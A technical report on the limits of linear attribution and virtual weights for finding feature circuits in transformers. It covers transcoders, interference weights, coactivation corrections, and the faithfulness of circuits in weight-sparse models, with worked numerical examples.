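# When aligned feature directions mislead: the limits of linear attribution for finding circuits in transformers

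## How write and read directions are used to infer circuits

Mechanistic interpretability research aims to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In language models, these parts are usually features, which are patterns of internal activity that ideally correspond to something a person can name, such as a surname, an opening bracket, or the idea of a sport. A circuit is a set of features that act on one another to produce some output. Researchers can now extract millions of features, but the connections between them are harder to establish. A common way to guess at these connections is to compare directions in the model's internal state. An active feature adds a vector to that state, and every feature responds to one particular direction in it. If the vector that feature A adds lines up with the direction that feature B responds to, this suggests that A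 drives B but does not prove it.

This inference is often correct. In one idealised setting it is numerically exact, but that exactness depends on a few assumptions that real language models satisfy only some of the time.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. They called these operations "reading" and "writing", and researchers still use the terms. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

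The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each has several heads, and each head has two separable parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position takes from itself and from earlier positions. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is a constant matrix that transforms the information the head moves. MLP layers act on each position separately. They multiply the stream by a matrix, pass the result through thousands of nonlinear units called neurons, and multiply by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the stream with an "unembedding" vector for every possible next token. These inner products, called logits, determine each token's probability.

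Before a layer reads the stream, most models normalise it, which roughly means dividing the vector by a measure of its size. This divisor, called the normalisation denominator, depends on everything in the stream.

### Features and their two directions

Single neurons make poor units for a circuit diagram because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each concept over many of them and letting the representations overlap. The residual stream is especially short of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

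Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder, the simplest kind, takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to match $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, often at least 32 times as many according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing an open-source library for this kind of analysis. Each entry of $z$ is one feature. The entry's value on a given token is the feature's activation, the matching row of $W_{enc}$ is its read direction, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its write direction.

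Autoencoders describe a model's state well, but they are awkward for describing its computation. To learn how an autoencoder feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole layer. It has the same two equations as an autoencoder, but it is trained to produce the MLP layer's output rather than reconstruct its input. Its read directions act on the MLP's input and its write directions add up to the MLP's output, with no neurons between one transcoder feature and the next.

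Two groups built circuit methods on this idea in 2024. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them about as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders with autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Most people now build on the version in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

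The function $f$ needs a definition of its own. A feature's pre-activation $h$ is the value it computes from its input before $f$ applies: the inner product of the read direction and the stream, plus any bias. The 2024 transcoders used the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, which has a threshold $\theta$ that each feature learns in training:

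$$a = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

ReLU is the case $\theta = 0$. With a positive threshold, the activation stays at zero until $h$ passes $\theta$, then jumps to the full value of $h$.

### From alignment to an attribution edge

Because the residual stream is a sum, a feature's pre-activation is a sum too. Take a source feature $s$ with write direction $d_s$ and activation $a_s$, and a target feature $t$ in a later layer with read direction $e_t$. The source puts $a_s d_s$ into the stream. When the target reads the stream, that piece contributes $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to $h_t$, whatever else the stream contains. The factor in brackets is the virtual weight:

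$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for whole layers, where it means the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. For a cross-layer feature, $d_s$ is the sum of its write directions at all layers between its own and the target's.

$V$ is useful because it is computed from the weights alone, without a prompt, and gives some information about how the two features relate on every text. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to interpret an early feature in GPT-2 Small. They took the inner product of its read direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk". The feature evidently responds to Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames, and they found this without looking at any text on which it fired.

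In a harder exercise, Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what a mid-depth feature responds to from weights and activations, without seeing any of the text. Tracing back from the feature, which was in layer 8, they found strong contributions from a semicolon feature at the current token and from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they then looked at the texts that activated it most, they found semicolons in strings like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is fair evidence that aligned directions carry real information, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead, and the researchers acknowledged that a few qualitative case studies leave that open.

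A virtual weight says what the source would contribute per unit of activation. To say what it did contribute on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues define the attribution edge

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight $V_{st}$ plus the contributions of all linear routes through attention heads, including routes through several heads in a row. When a head moves information from the source's position to the target's, it multiplies the source's vector by the attention weight between those positions and by the head's OV matrix, and the target reads the result. If source and target are at the same token and no head carries anything between them, $w_{s\to t}$ equals $V_{st}$. An effect that passes through another feature appears in the graph as a path of two or more edges and does not count towards this edge.

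The routes through heads are linear only if the attention weights are constants. In the real model they aren't, since the QK circuit computes them from the same stream that the source writes to. The normalisation denominators move as well. So for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They swap the MLP layers for transcoder features, fix the attention patterns and denominators at the values the original model produced on that prompt, and add error terms that make up whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The result reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, on that one prompt. Within it, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature, and therefore

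$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where the sum runs over all earlier active features, the token embeddings and the error terms, and $b_t$ collects the constant biases. (The formula as printed in *Circuit Tracing* sums $w$ instead of $A$, an evident slip, since the surrounding text describes a sum over edges.) Dunefsky and colleagues reach the same expression for pairs of features by assuming that the target is active, which lets them drop the ReLU, and by setting the bias aside.

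Edges can be negative, and an edge can be larger than the total it belongs to. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets, using a string of digits with one pair of brackets nested in another. A feature for the opening bracket contributed 104% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the first digits inside the outer bracket, and 314% at a digit after the inner bracket had closed. Other contributions cancelled the surplus, with most of the suppression coming from a feature for the closing bracket. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution came through a single attention head. These edges are consistent with counting brackets, but a contribution of 314% is hard to interpret as a share of the credit.

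Linear attribution uses these edges to assign influence while holding the model's nonlinear parts fixed. It takes less compute than removing features one at a time to measure their effects. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges that lead into it, whereas each removal needs a new forward pass, and a short prompt can have thousands of active features.

### Patching, ablation and causal influence

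Patching means replacing an activation during a forward pass and measuring what changes downstream. Ablation is patching that removes a component by setting its output to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to a value resampled from another input. Both are experiments on a running model, unlike an attribution edge, which is a calculation about the model.

The original model contains no transcoder features, so to ablate one, the experimenter subtracts $a_s d_s$ from the output of the MLP layer that the feature describes and lets the rest of the model run. From here on, the causal influence of a source means the change in the target's activation, or in the model's output, that results through all pathways from changing the source in the original model in this way. Hanna and colleagues similarly distinguish a feature's total effect, which is how setting it to zero changes the model's performance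 through all pathways, from the direct effect of one feature on another, which an edge records.

Not every published ablation measures causal influence in this full sense. In their validation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their original values and, because cross-layer features write to many layers, held the MLP outputs fixed throughout the range of layers they intervened on. They point out that under these restrictions a direct edge almost has to agree with the experiment, since both amount to the same inner product. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the predicted effects continue past the first target.

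### A case where alignment and ablation agree

A three-dimensional residual stream is enough to show the agreement. Suppose the source has write direction $d_s = (1, 2, 0)$ and activation $a_s = 2$. The target, one layer up at the same token, has read direction $e_t = (0.5, 0.5, 1)$, threshold $\theta = 0.5$ and no bias. The rest of the stream sums to $r = (1, 0, 0.5)$. There is no normalisation, and the dictionary describes the MLP layers perfectly.

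The virtual weight is $1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 1 = 1.5$, so the edge is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The rest of the stream contributes $r \cdot e_t = 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1$. The pre-activation is therefore $3 + 1 = 4$, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 4.

Suppose we ablate the source by setting its activation to zero. The stream at the target's input changes from $(3, 4, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0, 0.5)$, and the target's pre-activation falls to 1. That is still above 0.5, so the target's activation is 1. The target's activation has fallen by exactly 3, the value of the edge.

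The agreement extends to the output. If the target's write direction has an inner product of 0.4 with a token's unembedding vector, that token's logit drops by $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ through this route. The logit also loses the source's direct contribution.

Even here, the edge matches the effect of only one kind of ablation, setting the source to zero. If the source's average activation is 0.5 and the experimenter sets it to that instead, the target falls by $(2 - 0.5) \times 1.5 = 2.25$. Both results are correct, but the first measures what the source contributes compared with being absent, and the second measures its contribution compared with a typical text.

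The numbers come out equal because the example meets five conditions.

1. The source is active. If $a_s$ were zero on this prompt, ablating it would change nothing, although the virtual weight would still be 1.5.
2. The target is above its threshold both before and after. With $\theta = 2$ the ablation would switch the target off and cost it 4 rather than 3. With $\theta = 5$ the target would have been silent all along, and the same edge of 3 would correspond to no change in its activation at all.
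3. No other path responds. Suppose the source also excites a third feature that lowers the target's pre-activation by 2. Removing the source then removes that brake too, and the target loses 1 instead of 3.
4. The attention patterns and normalisation denominators do not move. Part of $r$ may have arrived through a head whose pattern depends on the source.
5. The dictionary matches the model, meaning that the original MLP layers respond to the change as the transcoder features would.

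The denominators in the fourth condition can cause larger errors than one might expect. Suppose the model divides the stream by its length before the target reads it. The length is about 5.02 with the source and 1.12 without it, so the pre-activation is $4 / 5.02 = 0.80$ before the ablation and $1 / 1.12 = 0.89$ after it. Removing the source makes the target slightly *more* active, even though the edge, with the denominator fixed at 5.02, is $+0.60$. This three-dimensional example greatly exaggerates the effect, because a single feature usually makes up a small part of the stream in a real model. The problem isn't limited to toy examples, though. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing normalisation is why the effects of a perturbation in their local replacement model differ so much in size from those in the original after a few layers.

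All five conditions can fail without changing how well $d_s$ and $e_t$ are aligned. The two vectors contain no information about whether the source and target ever fire together, where the target's threshold lies, or what else reads from the source. How often these failures matter has to be measured, and the early evidence was fairly encouraging. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs assigned to one feature over another and the effect on the second of ablating the first with attention frozen.

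### Three quantities that look alike

People use "aligned" to mean quite different things about two features. In the example above, we can calculate a number for each meaning once we give the target its own write direction, say $d_t = (2, -1, 0)$.

| Quantity | Formula | Depends on the prompt? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write–read inner product (virtual weight) | $d_s \cdot e_t$ | No | 1.5 |
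| Write–write cosine similarity | $\cos(d_s, d_t)$ | No | 0 |
| Attribution edge | $a_s\, w_{s \to t}$ | Yes | 3 |

Write–write cosine similarity compares what two features add to the stream. When it is high, the two features affect later layers in similar ways, which is a reason to suspect that they represent similar things. It doesn't measure whether one drives the other. In the example, the source strongly excites the target even though their write directions are perpendicular. Conversely, a feature with write direction $(2, 4, 0)$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with the source, but if its read direction is $(2, -1, 3)$, the virtual weight from the source to it is $2 - 2 + 0 = 0$.

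A virtual weight correctly identifies the two features in a possible connection and the connection's sign. It doesn't show whether the model ever uses that connection, and a dictionary with millions of features contains many large weights between features that never fire together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study of a one-layer transformer, concludes that virtual weights are "not inherently misleading" but that ranking connections by them doesn't reliably put the most helpful ones at the top.

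Rankings by raw virtual weight also depend on how the dictionary's training happened to scale its features. Multiplying the source's read direction, threshold and bias by 10 and dividing its write direction by 10 leaves the dictionary's output unchanged. The source's activation is now 20 and its virtual weight to the target is 0.15, so it would rank much lower among the target's inputs, even though the edge is still $20 \times 0.15 = 3$. A comparison of edges into the same target does not depend on the scale of the sources. Rescaling the target's own read direction changes all its incoming edges, and the pre-activation they add up to, by the same factor.

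## Large weights between features that never act together

Two features can have a large virtual weight between them simply because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a dictionary has features. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some unrelated pairs end up well aligned. The size of a weight therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Why unrelated features overlap

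Suppose a model's only task is to pass the activations of five features through two dimensions unchanged. Each feature has one unit vector that serves as both its read and its write direction. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other four, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the five vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each feature has a virtual weight of $\cos 72^\circ = 0.31$ to its two neighbours and $\cos 144^\circ = -0.81$ to the other two.

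This usually does little harm. If every feature has a ReLU and a bias of $-0.31$, and only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, then its output is $1 - 0.31 = 0.69$. Its two neighbours get $0.31 - 0.31 = 0$, and the other two features get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output is a bit too small, but only the correct feature is active. The model fails when features 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, each have an activation of 1 and feature 1 is inactive. Features 2 and 5 each get 1 from themselves, $-0.81$ from the other and $-0.31$ from the bias. The total is $-0.12$, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 1 gets $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$, so the only feature active in the output is one that was absent from the input. If combinations like this are rare, these errors do little harm overall, and the model can represent five features instead of two.

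No arrangement avoids the overlap. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, each with a virtual weight of 1 to itself, the average squared weight between different features is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

The full table of virtual weights passes through $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, and a matrix of that rank with $n$ ones on its diagonal must have squared entries that add up to at least $n^2/d$. This holds even if the vectors for reading and writing are different. The pentagon's average squared weight between different features is 0.375, exactly the minimum. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the minimum corresponds to a typical weight of only about 0.06, but if the directions were random, the largest inner products among the roughly 8.4 million pairs would be around 0.3. Sorting connections by size puts these accidental large weights near the top of the list, where people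 look first.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a larger version of this identity task, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They proposed two definitions of an interference weight. The first counts as interference any difference between the model's virtual weights and those of an ideal model with room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone leaves the loss, the penalty that training minimises, unchanged or lower. The two can disagree, because a weight that the ideal model lacks may still help by cancelling another weight's interference. From here on, this report uses the second definition, since nobody has the ideal version of a real language model to compare with.

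Their toy models also show why size is a poor guide. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies from different random starts, the useful weights came out clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. In a third experiment they used two groups of 100 features, such that features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and included very large negative ones. This makes sense, because training penalises interference only on inputs where it happens. If two features never occur together, nothing pushes their directions apart. (The note describes all of its results as preliminary and asks readers to hold them with low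 confidence.)

There is some evidence of this in a larger model too. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from a dictionary for their 18-layer research model and checked which of those features' connections joined features that were ever active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They consider this suggestive rather than conclusive, because those tokens may not have included the rare texts where the connections matter.

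### The token "IN" and the ending "utions"

Showing that a particular weight is interference requires measuring its effect on the loss. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer of 2.9 million parameters that they trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term. The model has no normalisation, so apart from the attention patterns and the feature thresholds, every path between tokens, positions, features and logits is a fixed product of matrices.

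Writing these products out in full gives six families of virtual weights. Three run directly between tokens or positions, features, and logits. Two pass through the OV circuits, and the last consists of QK weights, which set how strongly one token attends to another. Together they contain 331,350,016 weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Most of the increase comes from attention, because each of the four heads has its own table for every pair of endpoints.

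The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has just read "IN" and has to predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. For this prediction, the direct path as a whole favours " Mrs", the attention path favours the lower-case "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation to which all three paths give a fairly high score.

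The "utions" weight connects two ordinary vocabulary tokens by a path that doesn't pass through the transcoder. A badly learned dictionary feature therefore can't explain it, although such features could easily have strange connections.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. They estimate this as

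$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight contributes to each logit on a given token, $p$ is the model's output distribution, and the expectation runs over the training text. This is a second-order approximation, based on what statisticians call the Fisher information, to the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability.

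For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$, with source activation $s$, the formula simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target token is very unlikely to be next whenever the source is active. For example, suppose a source token makes up one in every thousand tokens. A weight of 2 from it to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of $2 \times 10^{-8}$. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 4,000 times as large even though the weight is half the size.

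Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the experimenter ablates the weight. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A positive value means that the model does worse without the weight. For weights into a logit, the average has an exact form:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

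where $t$ is the correct next token and the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ equals 1 when that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $sw = 2$ and $p_j = 0.01$, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats each time $j$ is wrong and raises it by about 1.99 each time $j$ is right. At those values the weight pays for itself as long as $j$ really does come next about once in 230 cases. Since "utions" never comes next, every term in its average is negative, and the weight is certain to be harmful.

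The weight from "IN" to "utions" is also about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. When Turner and colleagues re-sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top entries, which were all upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. Effectiveness also varies far more than size across these weights. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, but 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

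The virtual weights of some features show their roles correctly even without re-sorting. One transcoder feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the East Asian full stop and the byte fragments from which the model assembles Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". Re-sorting these weights barely changes the list.

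A feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, falls in between. Its largest raw weights connect it to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones. The weights into a newline feature mislead for a different reason, related to attention. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and moderately effective ones could help or harm. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

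### What remains after filtering

If most virtual weights are useless, we should be able to delete them and read the rest as a circuit diagram. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights left (approx.) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
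| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

For scale, the intact model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 8.32. Deleting the smallest weights first did far worse at every level, which is probably the study's clearest evidence against ranking connections by size.

The deletions that do little harm to performance still leave too many virtual weights to make the model much easier to read, though. With 85% deleted, there are still about 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches the original's size, seriously damages performance. A better filter probably wouldn't change this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent still did when counting only those whose confidence interval excluded zero.

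A more hopeful calculation in the study is that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, would be enough to keep 90% of the sample's total helpfulness. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These figures assume that the effects of removing single weights add up when many are removed at once, and Turner and colleagues expect that they don't quite. In the same sample, the total harm done by the harmful weights is about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. This suggests that interference does very little harm to the model itself, though it is much more of a problem for someone trying to read the weights.

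Turner and colleagues attribute the problem to the units of description rather than the filter. A computation that looks dense in terms of individual tokens and features might be sparse in other terms. For instance, if the model works partly with categories such as languages or parts of speech, one rule about a category will show up as thousands of separate token-to-token weights, all of them helpful. They haven't found such a description, so this is still a conjecture. It's also unclear how far the exact percentages would carry over to other models, since this one was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

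### Correcting weights with coactivation

Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss is hopeless for a dictionary with millions of features. A cheaper approach is to record how often and how strongly pairs of features are active together, and to shrink the weights between pairs that aren't. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions of this. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, from source $s$ to target $t$ is

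$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

This is the average contribution along the direct path, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, the second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

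$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

If the two features are never active together, both corrections give zero, however large $V_{st}$ is. Unlike raw virtual weights, the corrected values also don't depend on the source feature's arbitrary scale.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a "Say a game name" feature, which promotes the names of games as the next token in their 18-layer model. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they re-sorted the connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Many of the unrelated features dropped out, while the most interpretable ones from the original list, another "Say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, remained.

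It is tempting to read this as a filter that removes noise and leaves the real weights in place, but TWERA does more than that. Suppose three sources feed one target:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average source activation, weighted by target activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |

The correction rightly discards A, but it ranks C almost level with B because C is strongly active whenever the target is, even though C's weight is fifty times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. The new ranking therefore depends heavily on which features occur in the same texts, which can make a list look more sensible to a reader whether or not the connections affect the target. Both corrections also leave out connections through attention, and they handle inhibition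 badly because a source that always silences its target is never active at the same time.

Still, these approximations work better than one might expect. Turner and colleagues compared a modified form of expected attribution with effectiveness in their one-layer model and found the two quite similar. They consider effectiveness an improvement because it traces a contribution through to the output probabilities, but they doubt that refining the metric further is the best use of time.

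### Two-digit addition

Another way around interference is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, an interactive map shows 2,931 features prominent on these problems, out of dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features. Within this set, they could interpret most of the virtual weights without correcting for coactivation.

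The connections form a recognisable procedure for adding two numbers. Some features detect one of the numbers, its last digit, or its rough size. These feed "lookup table" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on this circuit, and the results were largely consistent with the diagram.

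There is a mathematical reason for the middle step. If a feature reads the two numbers $x$ and $y$ separately, its pre-activation has the form $h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)$, which means that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature that recognised every sum of 5 would have to be active for both terms on the left. At least one term on the right would then also be above the threshold, so the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't compute a general "sum is 5" feature from separate numbers in one step, and the virtual weights show the extra step it needs.

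Restricting the domain removes most of the unrelated features that could interfere, but I don't think that explains all of the improvement. Researchers can also describe each addition feature exactly by plotting its activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues had made many mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text examples, such as taking a 6 + 9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. A wrong label like that can make a useful connection look meaningless. Some of the weights that seem meaningless in the full dictionary may therefore be real connections between mislabelled features, so counting confusing connections does not measure interference.

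### Training models with fewer connections

All of these methods try to thin out a dense set of connections. The alternative is to train for few connections from the start. Turner and colleagues describe a proposal to do this in the dictionary, using a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder that masks virtual weights during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Training chooses the mask by its effect on reconstruction, so the mask can keep inhibitory weights that coactivation statistics would discard. An early trial on a six-layer model gave moderately encouraging results, but at around a hundred connections per feature, many features never activated. The attention patterns also still had to come from the original model.

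Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the language model itself sparse. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few of the residual stream's dimensions. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

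For each task, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream) that could still perform it, with every other node fixed at its average activation. When sparse and dense models predicted equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The sparse circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes whether a token contains a quotation mark and, if so, which type. A later attention head uses the signal for the mark's presence to find the opening mark, then copies the signal for its type to the end of the string.

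Gao and colleagues also confirmed a prediction based on one of their circuits. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and lead to the wrong number of closing brackets. The full model, and dense models of similar ability, did make this mistake on long nested lists, which is much better evidence for the circuit than a tidy diagram. However, the circuits are not cleanly separated from the rest of the network. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without the task to guide them.

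A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models to reach the frontier. They have begun to train sparse models whose internal states can be translated to and from those of an existing dense model, but so far have only preliminary results on small models.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

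Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main findings on natural-language tasks but found that the small circuits often didn't work in the same way as the models they came from.

One test used a deliberately absurd task. The sensible version asks the model to continue a sentence like "when Rita went out," with "she" or "he" to match the name. In the absurd version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this, yet the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task needed only about 10 nodes, so the results do differ. But since the search can find a circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, finding one for a skill it does have doesn't prove much.

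Circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. In one case, an attention head attended back to the name in the original model but attended equally to every token in the extracted circuit. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the original model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

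Drori also tested how the circuits generalise, using sentences with two names in which the pronoun has to match the first. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 produced an accurate circuit, but many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

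Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions to the right answer can look decisive. When Drori froze the normalisation denominators at their original values, the circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful, since generalisation improved in a larger model and got worse in a smaller one. A comment on the post suggests the broader cause may be that, with so many nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel.

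This is strong evidence against judging circuits by size and accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but now suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The result is not evidence against weight-sparse training itself, because the fault Drori identifies is in the search for circuits after training.

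Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid that search by testing MLP weights one at a time over ordinary text. They remove a weight, see where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short program that identifies the positions where the weight matters. Then they restore the weight only at those positions. The program passes if this undoes at least 75% of the damage to the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25%, and the program picks out no more than half of all positions. It counts as robust if it also keeps working on ten further samples of text.

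By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were robustly interpretable. In Drori's models, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for a dense one with the same architecture, so sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The rest aren't necessarily interference, since a weight can also fail because its role is too complicated to describe briefly. But some of the nonzero weights have effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise. This casts some doubt on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment by one of the sparse models' creators, which claims that this kind of training leaves no interference weights.

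## Matching features by the similarity of their directions

A quicker way to link features is to ignore read directions and look for features in neighbouring layers with nearly the same write direction. For example, if the write directions of a feature after layer 12 and another after layer 13 have a cosine similarity close to 1, the first feature is a plausible predecessor of the second.

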